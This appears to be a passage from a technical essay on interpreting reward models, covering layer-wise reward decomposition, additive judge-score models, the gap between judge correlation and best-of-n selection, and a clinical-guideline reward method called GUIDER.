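$$r = b + w^{\top}h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{32} \big(w^{\top}a_\ell + w^{\top}m_\ell\big)$$

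Here h₀ represents the input text, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the contributions of the two parts of layer ℓ. A model with 32 layers has 64 of these contributions, which a reader could rank by size, as with the curves of a GAM.

The paper on *reward-lens* tests whether the parts with the largest terms also affect the reward most. For each of the 64 parts, it replaces the part's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and records how much the reward changes. The rank correlation between the size of a part's term and the change in reward averaged −0.256 for the reward model Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Each average comes from only three pairs of answers, so the exact values are uncertain, but none of the six correlations was above 0.13.

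In one of the Skywork pairs, the largest term was 5.6 points and came from the last layer. The replacement with the largest effect was in the first layer and changed the reward by 30 points. The first layer adds little to the reward directly, but every later layer depends on its output.

A GAM avoids this because each of its terms has its own input. In a neural network, changing one part changes the terms of all the parts after it, even though the terms still add up exactly.

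Judge scores are somewhere in between. Each of the ten curves in the multi-judge GAM has its own input, but all ten inputs come from the same text. A policy can't shorten an answer without affecting its explanatory depth, and perhaps its clarity. The conciseness curve correctly shows how the reward changes when only the conciseness score changes, but there may be no way to rewrite an answer that changes only that score.

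### Good scores and poor choices

A judge whose scores agree well with human ratings overall can still be bad at choosing between answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, which many developers would accept. Landesberg then selected the answer that GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt, a procedure called *best-of-n*. This achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

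Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts lead to good answers from almost any model and others to bad ones, and the judge's scores reflected this. These differences made up 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent in the reference scores. They don't help to choose among answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also gave equal scores to about two thirds of the pairs it should have separated.

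Part of this depends on how the question is put. In a test with two answers at a time, GPT-5 achieved 61 per cent of the possible improvement when asked which was better, against 21 per cent when it scored them separately. Better judges help too. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and achieved 69 per cent of the possible improvement.

The R² of 0.575 in the multi-judge study has the same weakness, because it covers answers to many different prompts. Some of it could come from differences in how easy the prompts are. This could also affect the GAM's curves. If questions with simple factual answers get high truthfulness scores and high overall scores, the truthfulness curve will rise even if raters ignore truthfulness when they choose between two answers to the same question.

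Fitting the GAM to choices between two answers A and B to the same prompt would remove this effect. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference

$$\sum_j \big[f_j(c_j(x,A)) - f_j(c_j(x,B))\big]$$

so anything that raises both answers equally cancels. Such a fit would also match how the reward would be used, since best-of-n compares answers to one prompt, and so do many methods for training language models.

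### What would take the place of a guideline?

Doctors know what blood pressure a patient should have independently of any reward model, but a truthfulness score has no normal range outside the rubric that defines it. Since the rubric already makes higher scores better, a rising truthfulness curve agrees with it almost automatically. Predictions about the sizes of effects are more useful. For example, the harmlessness rubric reserves scores below 1 for critical violations, such as direct instructions for violence. A developer could require in advance that no combined gain in clarity, creativity and conciseness can make up for such a score, and anyone could check this from the heights of the four curves. The earlier version of the multi-judge GAM would probably fail this check because its harmlessness curve is flat.

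Medical answers can be compared with clinical guidelines. In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) trained language models to follow the steps of such guidelines, mainly for cancer. These include steps such as assessing the severity of a condition or ruling out a contraindication. They started from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and tested it on guideline-based cases. A language model judged how well its reasoning followed the guideline.

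| Training | Answer accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| The same, then rewards for correct answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Examples of correct answers with guideline steps | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then rewards for answers and steps | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| Bhatt and Zitnik's method, GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Learning the guideline steps raised adherence by 18 points but lowered accuracy by 14. Bhatt and Zitnik give two reasons why adherence and accuracy can differ. A correct series of steps may end with a diagnostic test when the question asks for something else, and several routes can lead to the same decision. For chest pain, British and Brazilian guidelines describe different steps towards the same blood test, so a reward based on one penalises a doctor who follows the other.

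GUIDER compares the model's steps with several plausible routes, and its reward is not additive:

$$R = A + \lambda A P$$

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, P measures agreement with the routes, and λ is 0.2. If P is 1, a correct answer gets a reward of 1.2 and a wrong one gets 0. The additive reward A + λP would give 0.2 to a wrong answer whose reasoning matched the routes. The product AP is a pair term like those in a GA2M. The experiment doesn't show how much this term contributes, because GUIDER also differs from the other methods by using several routes and learning to generate them during training.

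P counts the words that the model's steps share with the guideline routes, so a correct step in different words earns less than one that repeats the guideline's vocabulary. No graph of the reward would show this problem, and a clinician who saw the reward rise with "guideline agreement" would have good reason to approve it. To find the problem, the clinician would have to look at how the feature is computed, or test it with two answers that give the same advice in different words.
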